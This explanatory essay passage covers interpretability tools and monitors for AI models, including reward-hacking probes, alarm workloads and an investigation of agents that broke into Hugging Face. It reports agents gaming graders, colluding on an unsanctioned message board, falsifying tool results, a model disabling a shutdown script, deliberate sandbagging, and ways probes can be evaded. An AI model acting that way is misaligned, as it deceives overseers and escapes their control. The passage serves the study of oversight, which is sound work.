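The result can also depend on which layer the autoencoder reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the model that graded its answers, and to hide this. One symptom was a tendency to put chocolate in recipes. An autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned known flaws in the grader. Another, which read a layer two-thirds of the way through, produced descriptions that mentioned individual habits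 but not their common cause. The team knew from earlier work which layer to read, but an auditor with a new model would not.

An automated auditor could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data when the sparse autoencoder was at the right layer, though sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is a much stronger result than a set of attractive examples, because the researchers knew the right answer and compared the method with alternatives. But the autoencoder's advantage disappeared when the auditor could search only the early training data, where a search for "reward model" quickly turned up the relevant documents.

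### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

The verbaliser often invents details. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of activations from known texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text. General claims about the subject were more accurate than specific ones. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser correctly identified the topic as records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Such mistakes are hard to notice because they fit the subject.

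With more training, reconstruction improved, but the proportion of false claims stayed roughly constant and the writing got worse. False claims may have persisted because a false but related detail still helps the reconstructor. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting irrelevant ones. The pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

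Repetition is a better guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore looks for recurring themes and distrusts isolated details. Each additional token requires another 500 tokens of text. Relying on repetition also makes a signal at a single token, like the planned rhyme, harder to confirm.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" cannot be checked this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer a thought that a model would plausibly have, even if the activation does not contain it. A linear probe is much less able to invent something in this way. The Opus audit therefore depends heavily on corroboration from other methods, as did the discovery of the faulty training examples.

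Human readers make plausible mistakes too. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled Haiku's addition features from examples of text, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the error because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect to do worse on something like refusals, where there may be dozens of similar features and no complete list of cases to test.

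Anthropic plans to use natural language autoencoders to check for evaluation awareness in future audits. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary, raises the concern that developers might reward models for activations with harmless-looking descriptions. That could teach a model to get harmless descriptions from the verbaliser without removing the underlying problem. Auditors would then lose much of the benefit of having a source other than the model's own answers.

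## Watching agents: reward-hacking probes and the Hugging Face investigation

Most of the monitors described so far judge a prompt, an answer or a conversation. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers want to catch reward hacking in agents, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as its designers intended. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During earlier training, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. The grading program rewarded the copy, so training reinforced the cheating.

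The boundary is sometimes less clear. OpenAI found that most cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which would be sensible in ordinary programming work. The same command can be legitimate in one run and cheating in another, so anyone who labels examples for a probe has to know what the task allowed.

### A few tokens among millions

Agents' transcripts can run to many millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In a model with 93 layers, such as Kimi K3, a transcript of that length has 93 million monitoring points in the residual stream.

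Sampling works badly at this length. Anthropic's team took 50 samples per transcript in its Opus audit. If the decision to cheat is detectable at only 20 tokens in a million, that many random samples have a 0.1% chance of including any of them. A linear probe needs so little computing that it can score every token, and a reviewer can start reading at the token with the highest score.

However, scoring every token creates more chances for a false alarm, as Google DeepMind's team found with long Gemini prompts. If errors at different tokens were independent, a developer who wanted alarms on only 1% of harmless million-token runs would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100 million per token.

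Agents also run in parallel. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the cybersecurity experiments that led to the break-in, and some worked together. A monitor that scores each run separately may miss a plan whose steps are spread across hundreds of runs.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Two months after the incident, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) announced probes for this behaviour. The company first measured how often three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, cheated on three common agent benchmarks, and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

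Those rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's description covers models that copy a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves, recognise an evaluation, or reason about hidden tests. A model that reasons about hidden tests may still write an honest solution, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would do something harmful.

As in the earlier experiments on correctness, Goodfire found its signal using simple synthetic code examples and the difference-in-means method, which subtracts one average activation from another.

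Suppose the averages are [0.9, 0.2, 0.5] for cheating and [0.1, 0.3, 0.5] for honest work. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction [0.8, −0.1, 0]. The third number is zero because it is the same in both averages, as it might be if it only indicated that the text is code. A new activation of [0.7, 0.4, 0.9] scores 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52, while [0.2, 0.3, 0.8] scores 0.13. The method doesn't require searching for the best weights, and a language model can write the synthetic examples.

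Goodfire checked what the direction represents by finding the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a quirk of the training examples.

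The same check suggests a source of false alarms, because the model was reading about cheating in those passages, not cheating itself. The direction might also activate when an agent summarises a news story about the Hugging Face incident or fixes a loophole in a grading program. Henry (2026) makes the same point in *Unread, Not Unreadable* about his own probes, which detect that a concept is present but not whether the model intends to act on it.

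Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that check an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If this holds up, it is the strongest argument for the probes, because if they only caught what the text-based monitor catches, they would offer little beyond using less computing power. Goodfire again has a commercial interest in the result, and no outside team seems to have replicated it yet.

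*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a much smaller experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems using an answer checker with a deliberate bug. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment didn't test the harder cases in which a probe might have had an advantage. The result doesn't contradict Goodfire's claim about much larger models, but it shows why a probe needs to be compared with the simplest available check.

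### How many alarms people would have to review

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day, and a monitor catches 80% of the runs it is meant to catch. A reviewer who starts at the suspicious passage needs half an hour per alarm. The table shows the daily workload for different targets and false-alarm rates (the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags). All the numbers are invented.

| Target | Runs with the target behaviour | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Review time |
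|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious breaches | 10 | 1% | 8 | 100 | 54 hours |
| Serious breaches | 10 | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 9 hours |
| Any reward hacking | 5,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 50 | 2,025 hours |

In the first row, seven people working eight-hour days would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave enough work for about one person. Real probes may not catch 80% of their targets at either rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the high-stakes probe that McKenzie and colleagues built caught fewer than half of its targets.

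The last row uses the low end of Goodfire's range. At that rate, false alarms hardly matter, because the developer would need about 250 reviewers for the real ones alone. When half of all runs contain some form of cheating, people can't review every case even with a perfect monitor. Either the monitor has to separate serious cases from trivial ones, which requires severity labels, or software has to respond without human review. Goodfire suggests, for example, using the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks and fix them before training continues.

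At a larger scale, even an excellent monitor raises too many alarms to read. According to Goodfire, Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would raise about 48,000 false alarms on that many harmless transcripts.

OpenAI's new response procedure shows why the rate matters for live monitoring. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. With 108 such alerts a day, each taking the full half hour, staff would have more than two open at once on average. They would soon face pressure to raise the threshold or dismiss alerts quickly.

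Developers can also feed a probe's output directly into training, which removes the need for review. *Steering RL training* benchmarks such interventions on coding tasks with loopholes. In November 2026, Goodfire announced a technique that uses signals from inside a model as part of its training reward. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that one experiment gave models mathematics puzzles and an answer file they were told not to open. Ordinary training led them to open the file almost every time, and Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces such cheating.

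Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. One of its researchers predicts that larger models will represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. Training against a probe may also teach a model to avoid the direction the probe reads while continuing to cheat. Henry cites experiments in which researchers with access to a probe, or control over a model's training, reduced the probe's detection rate to zero.

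### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

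Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. A developer with too few reviewers could use both facts to decide which runs to examine first, without looking inside the model.

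OpenAI's report says that the agents were trying to find the solutions online, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that many already believed their tasks were impossible. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. This matters when labelling training examples, because a probe trained only on agents that steal answers to raise their own scores might not detect an agent that sacrifices its score to help others cheat.

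The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need 36 years to read them. A language model could process that much text in just over three minutes at the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, or about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for analysis of the message board.

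The automated readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators then had to check. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They saw no specific case of this but are not confident that they would have noticed one.

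Finding the right transcripts took several attempts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This estimate helps readers judge how complete the evidence is, and Barez and colleagues ask circuit researchers to provide the same kind of information.

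The collection also covered a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include how the behaviour had developed during training.

### Whether anyone examined the model's activations

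The investigators worked from the text of the message board and the transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. An internal OpenAI research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted access to it. These measures were a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but they also prevented anyone from testing explanations of its behaviour.

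OpenAI's report describes reviews of chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of runs, but doesn't mention activations or interpretability. Henry searched the investigators' 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Neither report indicates that anyone examined the model's activations, though OpenAI could have done work that it did not publish.

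Activations might have helped because parts of the transcripts were unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, all in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

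Goodfire goes further and treats the tampering as a case of models controlling their own chains of thought, but the investigation does not support this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, and OpenAI describes that reasoning as highly explicit about attempts to deceive the scorer. The chain of thought was good evidence in this incident, though it may not be in later models.

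### A monitor that nobody had switched on

OpenAI already had software for monitoring chains of thought, but had mostly used it on internal coding work rather than research experiments like these. The company says its current version "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight, and the report gives no false-alarm rate.

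Paging staff earlier might not have been enough either. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in the same evaluation that were using an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs, but it resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

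Henry concludes that the model could have been read, but nobody had read it. This is clearly right for text-based monitoring, since the software existed and OpenAI had not applied it to these runs. For activations, whether he is right depends on the tool. Nobody could have made attribution graphs for a thousand transcripts of this length, because one prompt of a few dozen words takes an experienced researcher an hour or more. Henry acknowledges that interpretability tools for long agent runs are immature, and quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team to that effect.

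A linear probe falls between these cases. Running one would have added almost nothing to OpenAI's computing costs, and Goodfire has since built probes for similarly ambitious models from simple synthetic examples. But in July 2026 Goodfire had not yet published its results, and OpenAI would have had to build a probe for its research model and test it on long runs before relying on its alarms. The obstacle was therefore mostly building and testing the probe, not the size of the model.

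OpenAI could still try this on the July transcripts, because it kept the model's weights. Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying the exact text through the same model reproduces its activations almost perfectly, though many of the July transcripts have small gaps. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, ten eight-GPU servers would need less than three hours to replay 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each. Very long transcripts would slow the model down, but even ten times as much computing would take about a day. OpenAI would first have to let researchers run the model again in a secure environment.

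## Whether oversight of model internals can keep pace with model size

Replaying transcripts helps investigators after something has gone wrong, but Filan (2020), in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, wanted developers to find the danger before they release a model. They would study the network closely enough to tell whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try, and would not deploy it if so. A commenter objected that this would cost far too much, and the two then debated whether the cost of understanding a network grows faster or slower than the cost of training it.

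### The argument about cost

The critic started from the most thoroughly studied network of the time, an image classifier that the researcher Chris Olah and his collaborators had worked on for several years and were perhaps getting close to understanding. The critic estimated their effort at ten person-years, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year, while training such a classifier cost about $50. Understanding the network had therefore cost 50,000 times as much as training it. The critic acknowledged that a fuller count of training costs, including researchers' time, tuning and data collection, would shrink the ratio. Those corrections reduce it by a factor of about 40, which still leaves it above 1,000.

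In the critic's best case, a network divides into modules that people can study separately, so a network twice as large takes twice as much work. The critic thought the work would probably grow faster than that, because people would struggle to identify the modules even if they existed.

Filan answered that training costs also grow faster than the network. He used published scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's prediction error (its loss) to the resources that go into it. The loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.05 as the training cost *C* rises, and in proportion to *N*^−0.08 as the number of parameters *N* rises. If both formulas describe the same loss, then

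*C^0.05 ∝ N^0.08, so C ∝ N^1.6*

Doubling the parameters then roughly triples the training cost. If the cost of understanding the model only doubles, it falls by a third relative to the cost of training. Filan admitted that combining the formulas this way might not be valid, but the critic accepted the result as a reasonable estimate. By this estimate, the relative cost of understanding rises only if its total cost grows faster than *N*^1.6, where *N* is the number of parameters. If it grew as *N*², a tenfold increase in parameters would multiply the cost of understanding by 100 and the cost of training by about 40.

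A falling ratio would not make the plan affordable, though. Suppose Filan is right about training and the work of understanding grows only in proportion to *N*. Starting from 50,000, the ratio would reach 1 once the network was about 68 million times larger. Training it and understanding it would then each cost about $170 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. This estimate ignores what researchers would learn along the way, which Filan rightly considered important. Still, the comparison with training costs can mislead, because a developer needs enough people to do the work, whatever the ratio.

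### Whether the work has to grow with the network

Later critics based the argument on labour. Most progress in AI has come from methods that improve with more computing power, whereas interpretability research needs more human work as models grow. Developers can buy chips much faster than they can train researchers.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a similar view, that faithful explanations become too complex to be useful as systems grow more complex. It replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. Goodfire adds that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations. These are good reasons to think that understanding is possible, but they do not show how many hours it takes. Biology also produces useful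 treatments without a complete account of any organism.

The evidence so far suggests that the time needed to explain a model's behaviour depends at least as much on the tools as on the model's size. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects and found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) reports that his team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels (an attention head in GPT-2 has 64 channels). A person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team had to train new models with very few connections. But Anthropic's researchers usually needed only an hour or two to read an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary commercial model.

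The number of explanations needed almost certainly grows with model size, because larger models can do more things, but the hours might still be manageable. If a model had 10,000 behaviours worth explaining and each took two hours, the job would take about 11 person-years, which a large developer could easily afford. However, nobody has a list of those behaviours, and Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight into only a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

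Explanations also have to be fairly independent of one another, or the work will grow faster than the number of behaviours. Filan hoped to train networks that divide into modules. Li and Subramani found that in ordinary language models, circuits for different tasks share many attention heads and MLP blocks, which is evidence against a clean division at that level.

The critic compared the task to understanding a laptop. Engineers design laptops to be understood, yet the critic doubted that anyone could explain, down to the logic gates, how one loads a website. Filan replied that only the developers need to understand a system, not every trained engineer. The analogy supports Filan more than the critic allowed, since a company can build a reliable laptop even if no employee understands all of it. Each engineer relies on written specifications for the parts others designed. A trained network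 comes without specifications, and the critic warned that any description people write for a module will omit details that could contain a problem. Filan suggested retraining the module until it fits the description. The critic guessed that this would work badly because no simple description would be accurate enough.

Automated readers could remove the limit on labour, but Filan's original plan restricts their use. He wanted networks to be inspected with trusted algorithms, and he excluded machine-learning systems unless someone had already verified them. A language model that explains another model's activations does not meet that standard. The Hugging Face investigators faced the same problem when they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

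Some researchers propose having software convert a model into a clear, modular form, leaving people only the final reading. Opponents reply that this automation would arrive only once AI systems can do nearly all AI research, which would be too late to prepare for those systems. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents did most of the reading but people had to check it, which suggests that useful automation comes in stages.

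### Two measurements of scale and interpretability

These arguments assume that a larger network is harder to understand, or at least no easier, and two groups have measured something close to this. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find individual units (single output channels of a layer) easier to understand in larger image classifiers. The team had reason to expect an improvement because a larger network has more units to divide its concepts among, so each unit might stand for fewer concepts. Earlier work had also found that models trained on more data make decisions more like those of people.

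Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. If the nine strong examples all showed stripes and one of the new images showed a zebra, the choice would be easy. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters.

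With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and the score varied little between models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and had the fewest parameters. Two of the newest architectures did slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million also made little difference. The 80% score overstates how interpretable the units are, because the new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Scores dropped sharply when the team used less extreme images.

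This result is only mildly discouraging. If units are about equally readable at every model size, the work of reading them all grows in proportion to their number, which is the best case that Filan's critic described. However, the study did not test whether people could work out how units interact. Its largest model was tiny by current standards, and many researchers now study features from sparse autoencoders instead of individual units.

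Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models do better, but for language models that the company trained to be interpretable. Guide Labs is in the business of building such models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It labelled its training text with a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts and added a concept module just before the layer that scores possible next tokens. The module divides the model's final internal vector into three parts:

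*final vector = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual*

The known concepts come from the library, the model finds the discovered concepts without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, every token's logit is the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If the known concepts contribute 3.0 to a logit, the discovered concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.5, then 90% of the 5.0 total comes from concepts.

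Guide Labs trained models across a thousandfold range of computing budgets and fitted the formula

*measure = limit ± (A × parameters^−α + B × tokens^−β)*

to four measures of interpretability. Here, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each measure. Larger models were better at detecting the labelled concepts and kept the known and discovered parts more distinct. More training text did most to make each concept promote words that fit its label. The fourth measure, the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, also improved with total compute. Guide Labs predicted all four for a model with 8 billion parameters by extrapolating from much smaller ones. Three predictions were close, and the model did better than predicted on the other.

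The two studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how parts of ordinary models would respond, and those models had not been trained to be readable. Guide Labs measured how well its models achieved goals built into their training. Larger models tend to get better at whatever their training rewards, so some improvement with size was to be expected. Zimmermann and colleagues had concluded that developers would have to optimise explicitly for interpretability, and Guide Labs' results suggest that this can work, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

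They are weaker evidence that people can oversee such a model. The concept module comes at the end of the network, so it shows which concepts raise a token's score but not how earlier layers arrived at those concepts. A model might do its deceptive planning in the earlier layers and pass only harmless-looking concepts to the module. The discovered concepts also have no names until someone works out what they mean. However, the same 33,000 labels serve models of every size, which counters the argument that human labour must grow with the network. Running the prediction test on people with Guide Labs' concepts, at several model sizes, would show whether the concepts also become easier to understand as models grow.

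### What has grown since GPT-2

Model size can mean several quantities, which have grown at very different rates. The largest AI companies rarely publish the dimensions of their best models, so most of the table compares GPT-2 XL, from 2019, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from 2026. The last row compares GPT-2 with Gemini.

| Quantity | Then | Now | Growth | Costs it drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 93 | 1.9 times | Layers to search; dictionaries to train |
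| Width of residual stream | 1,600 | 7,168 | 4.5 times | Size of each probe; storage per layer |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1,900 times | Patching experiments; replaying text |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | about 1 million tokens | 1,000 times | Storage, false alarms and reading time per input |

Parameter counts have grown fastest, roughly tripling every year, but they have little effect on the resources a probe needs. Recording the residual stream at every layer takes only 8.7 times as much storage per token for Kimi K3 as for GPT-2 XL. Parameter count matters more for activation patching, which requires extra forward passes.

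Input length causes much more trouble than model size. A recording of all of Kimi K3's layers on a million-token input would be about 8,500 times as large as one of GPT-2 XL's layers on the longest input it accepts, and almost all of that increase comes from the length of the text. False alarms and reading time also increase with length.

Use of the models has grown even faster than their size. Google said in May 2025 that its products and services were processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. Probes can easily handle this growth, but developers cannot add reviewers fast enough to keep up. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produced 10 false alarms, which take five hours to review. Fifty times as many agents would produce 500 false alarms a day, which would take 250 hours to review. To keep the workload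 the same, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.002%.

The difficulty of scaling probes depends less on the size of the network than on how much text it processes and how many people are available to deal with alarms. Probes also need more labelled data as the range of dangerous things a model can do grows. Filan and his critic did not address these factors in their argument, which was about a person's understanding of the whole network.

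### Two laboratories narrow their aims

Major interpretability teams have responded by focusing on problems that don't require complete understanding. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) already identified scalability as one of the main challenges and acknowledged that the team's long-term plan for it had often been unclear. The team was then working mostly on more basic problems.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had made disappointing progress. They add that most existing methods struggled with the behaviour the team now cared about, which involves large models working as agents and reasoning at length.

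Size was only part of the explanation. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and the team saw no sign that these would disappear. Networks also show self-repair. When a researcher disables one component, others partly compensate, so the experiment understates how much the component normally does. The team also saw no sign that methods for building inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for the largest systems. Guide Labs published its scaling results eight months later, but its 8-billion-parameter model is still far smaller than those systems.

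The team now begins with a specific safety problem, finds a task on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues give the example of an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

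Because the researchers needed only one direction, they could ignore nearly everything else in the network, and the work required hardly depended on the network's size. But they had to suspect that the model recognised the tests. Developers also cannot assume that test awareness always improves a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about a test's purpose, yet heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

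Sometimes no interpretability tool is necessary. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. After the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

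In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter criticizes the new approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories, and that researchers who demand results within ten years will miss such discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The history of science offers examples for both sides, but their underlying disagreement is about whether partial methods can reduce the risks from AI enough, which historical examples cannot settle. Nanda and colleagues do not ask everyone to abandon complete reverse-engineering, which they consider "one bet among several".

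Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had historically tried to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team changed its priorities partly because AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers needed to find out why.

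### Models that write down less of their reasoning

White-box monitoring is also more urgent, according to Lindsey, because newer models' written reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. Written reasoning has been one of the most useful sources of this evidence. It was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown experiment, and the Hugging Face investigators relied on it heavily. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

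The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes earlier signs of trouble from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The models' reasoning used words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" far more often than normal English does, and their meanings were hard to interpret. In one case, a model wrote down all ten correct answers to a test, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of those to wrong answers.

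In the same study, a model took more covert actions when the researchers removed references to being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such references. A model's written reasoning can therefore influence its behaviour even when a reader cannot fully understand it. Reasoning that never appears in the text is harder to oversee, because a monitor that reads only text cannot detect it unless the model's actions reveal it.

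A probe could still detect unwritten reasoning in the model's activations, but it would be harder to build because researchers use written reasoning to label training examples and check alarms. If an agent copies a forbidden file without comment, a reviewer can see the copying but may not be able to tell whether the agent knew it was forbidden. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this difficulty when they looked for unwritten evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and had to rely on indirect checks. Developers would therefore benefit from collecting labelled examples while models still write down much of their reasoning, although a probe trained on those examples may not work once models stop writing it down.

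### The remaining case for complete understanding

Some researchers think the field should continue to aim for complete understanding. Gao, speaking for himself and not OpenAI, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing messages. Each message reveals a little, and together they can give a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes false assumptions. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

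Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards completely understanding a model. In one test, they write an explanation of when a feature activates, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations with the predicted ones. If the explanation is complete, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. This supports Gao's claim that progress can be measured, but it also shows how far away complete understanding is.

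Gao proposes producing a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model with about 117 million parameters, then using what researchers learn to do the same for GPT-2. Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many parameters as GPT-1. Gao accepts that training models with very few connections will not itself scale to the largest systems, but he hopes it will reveal recurring patterns that lead to more efficient methods.

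A commenter on Gao's post doubts that people could understand a large model even with unlimited time, because it contains too much detail for anyone to hold in their head. At best, they could answer particular questions about it. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it, which again requires understanding everything. This is a strong objection to trying to prove that a model is safe, but a weaker one to Gao's comparison with a debugger, which programmers find useful even though it proves nothing about the rest of the program.

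Another commenter gives a better reason to want more than probes, which is that a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, whereas developers who understand the cause of a problem might be able to remove that cause directly. Nobody has yet shown this at the scale of a commercial model, but the possibility is a reason to keep funding ambitious interpretability research alongside work on monitors.

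### Known and unknown dangers

A lack of alarms from probes for particular dangers does not establish that a model is safe. Developers may be tempted to treat it as evidence of safety because probes take little enough compute to run on the largest models. OpenAI explains that ordinary tests have the same limitation because nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter, and the company often creates its fixed tests after it has identified a way in which a model fails.

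Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, does not expect interpretability to provide "robust guarantees", according to a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. Wiblin, the podcast host who interviewed him in 2025, describes a more modest goal of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. If the two figures were independent, researchers would detect a concept 81% of the times the model used one. The missed 19% are more worrying than a random sample would be, because concepts that are rare, or that nobody has thought to label, are more likely to be among them.

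A small calculation shows how much reassurance a probe can give. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and a probe would detect that tendency 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the probe stays silent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

*(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%*

Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a different danger, which nobody had in mind when choosing the training examples. If the probe cannot detect this danger, the absence of an alarm leaves the chance at 10%. If the probe happens to generalise and would detect it 20% of the time, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to 8.2%. Adding probes for other known dangers would not help unless they also generalised to this one. Developers can estimate the probe's 90% detection rate by testing it on examples of the danger it was built to detect. They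 have no examples of a danger nobody has thought of, so they cannot tell whether the probe would detect it 20% of the time or never.
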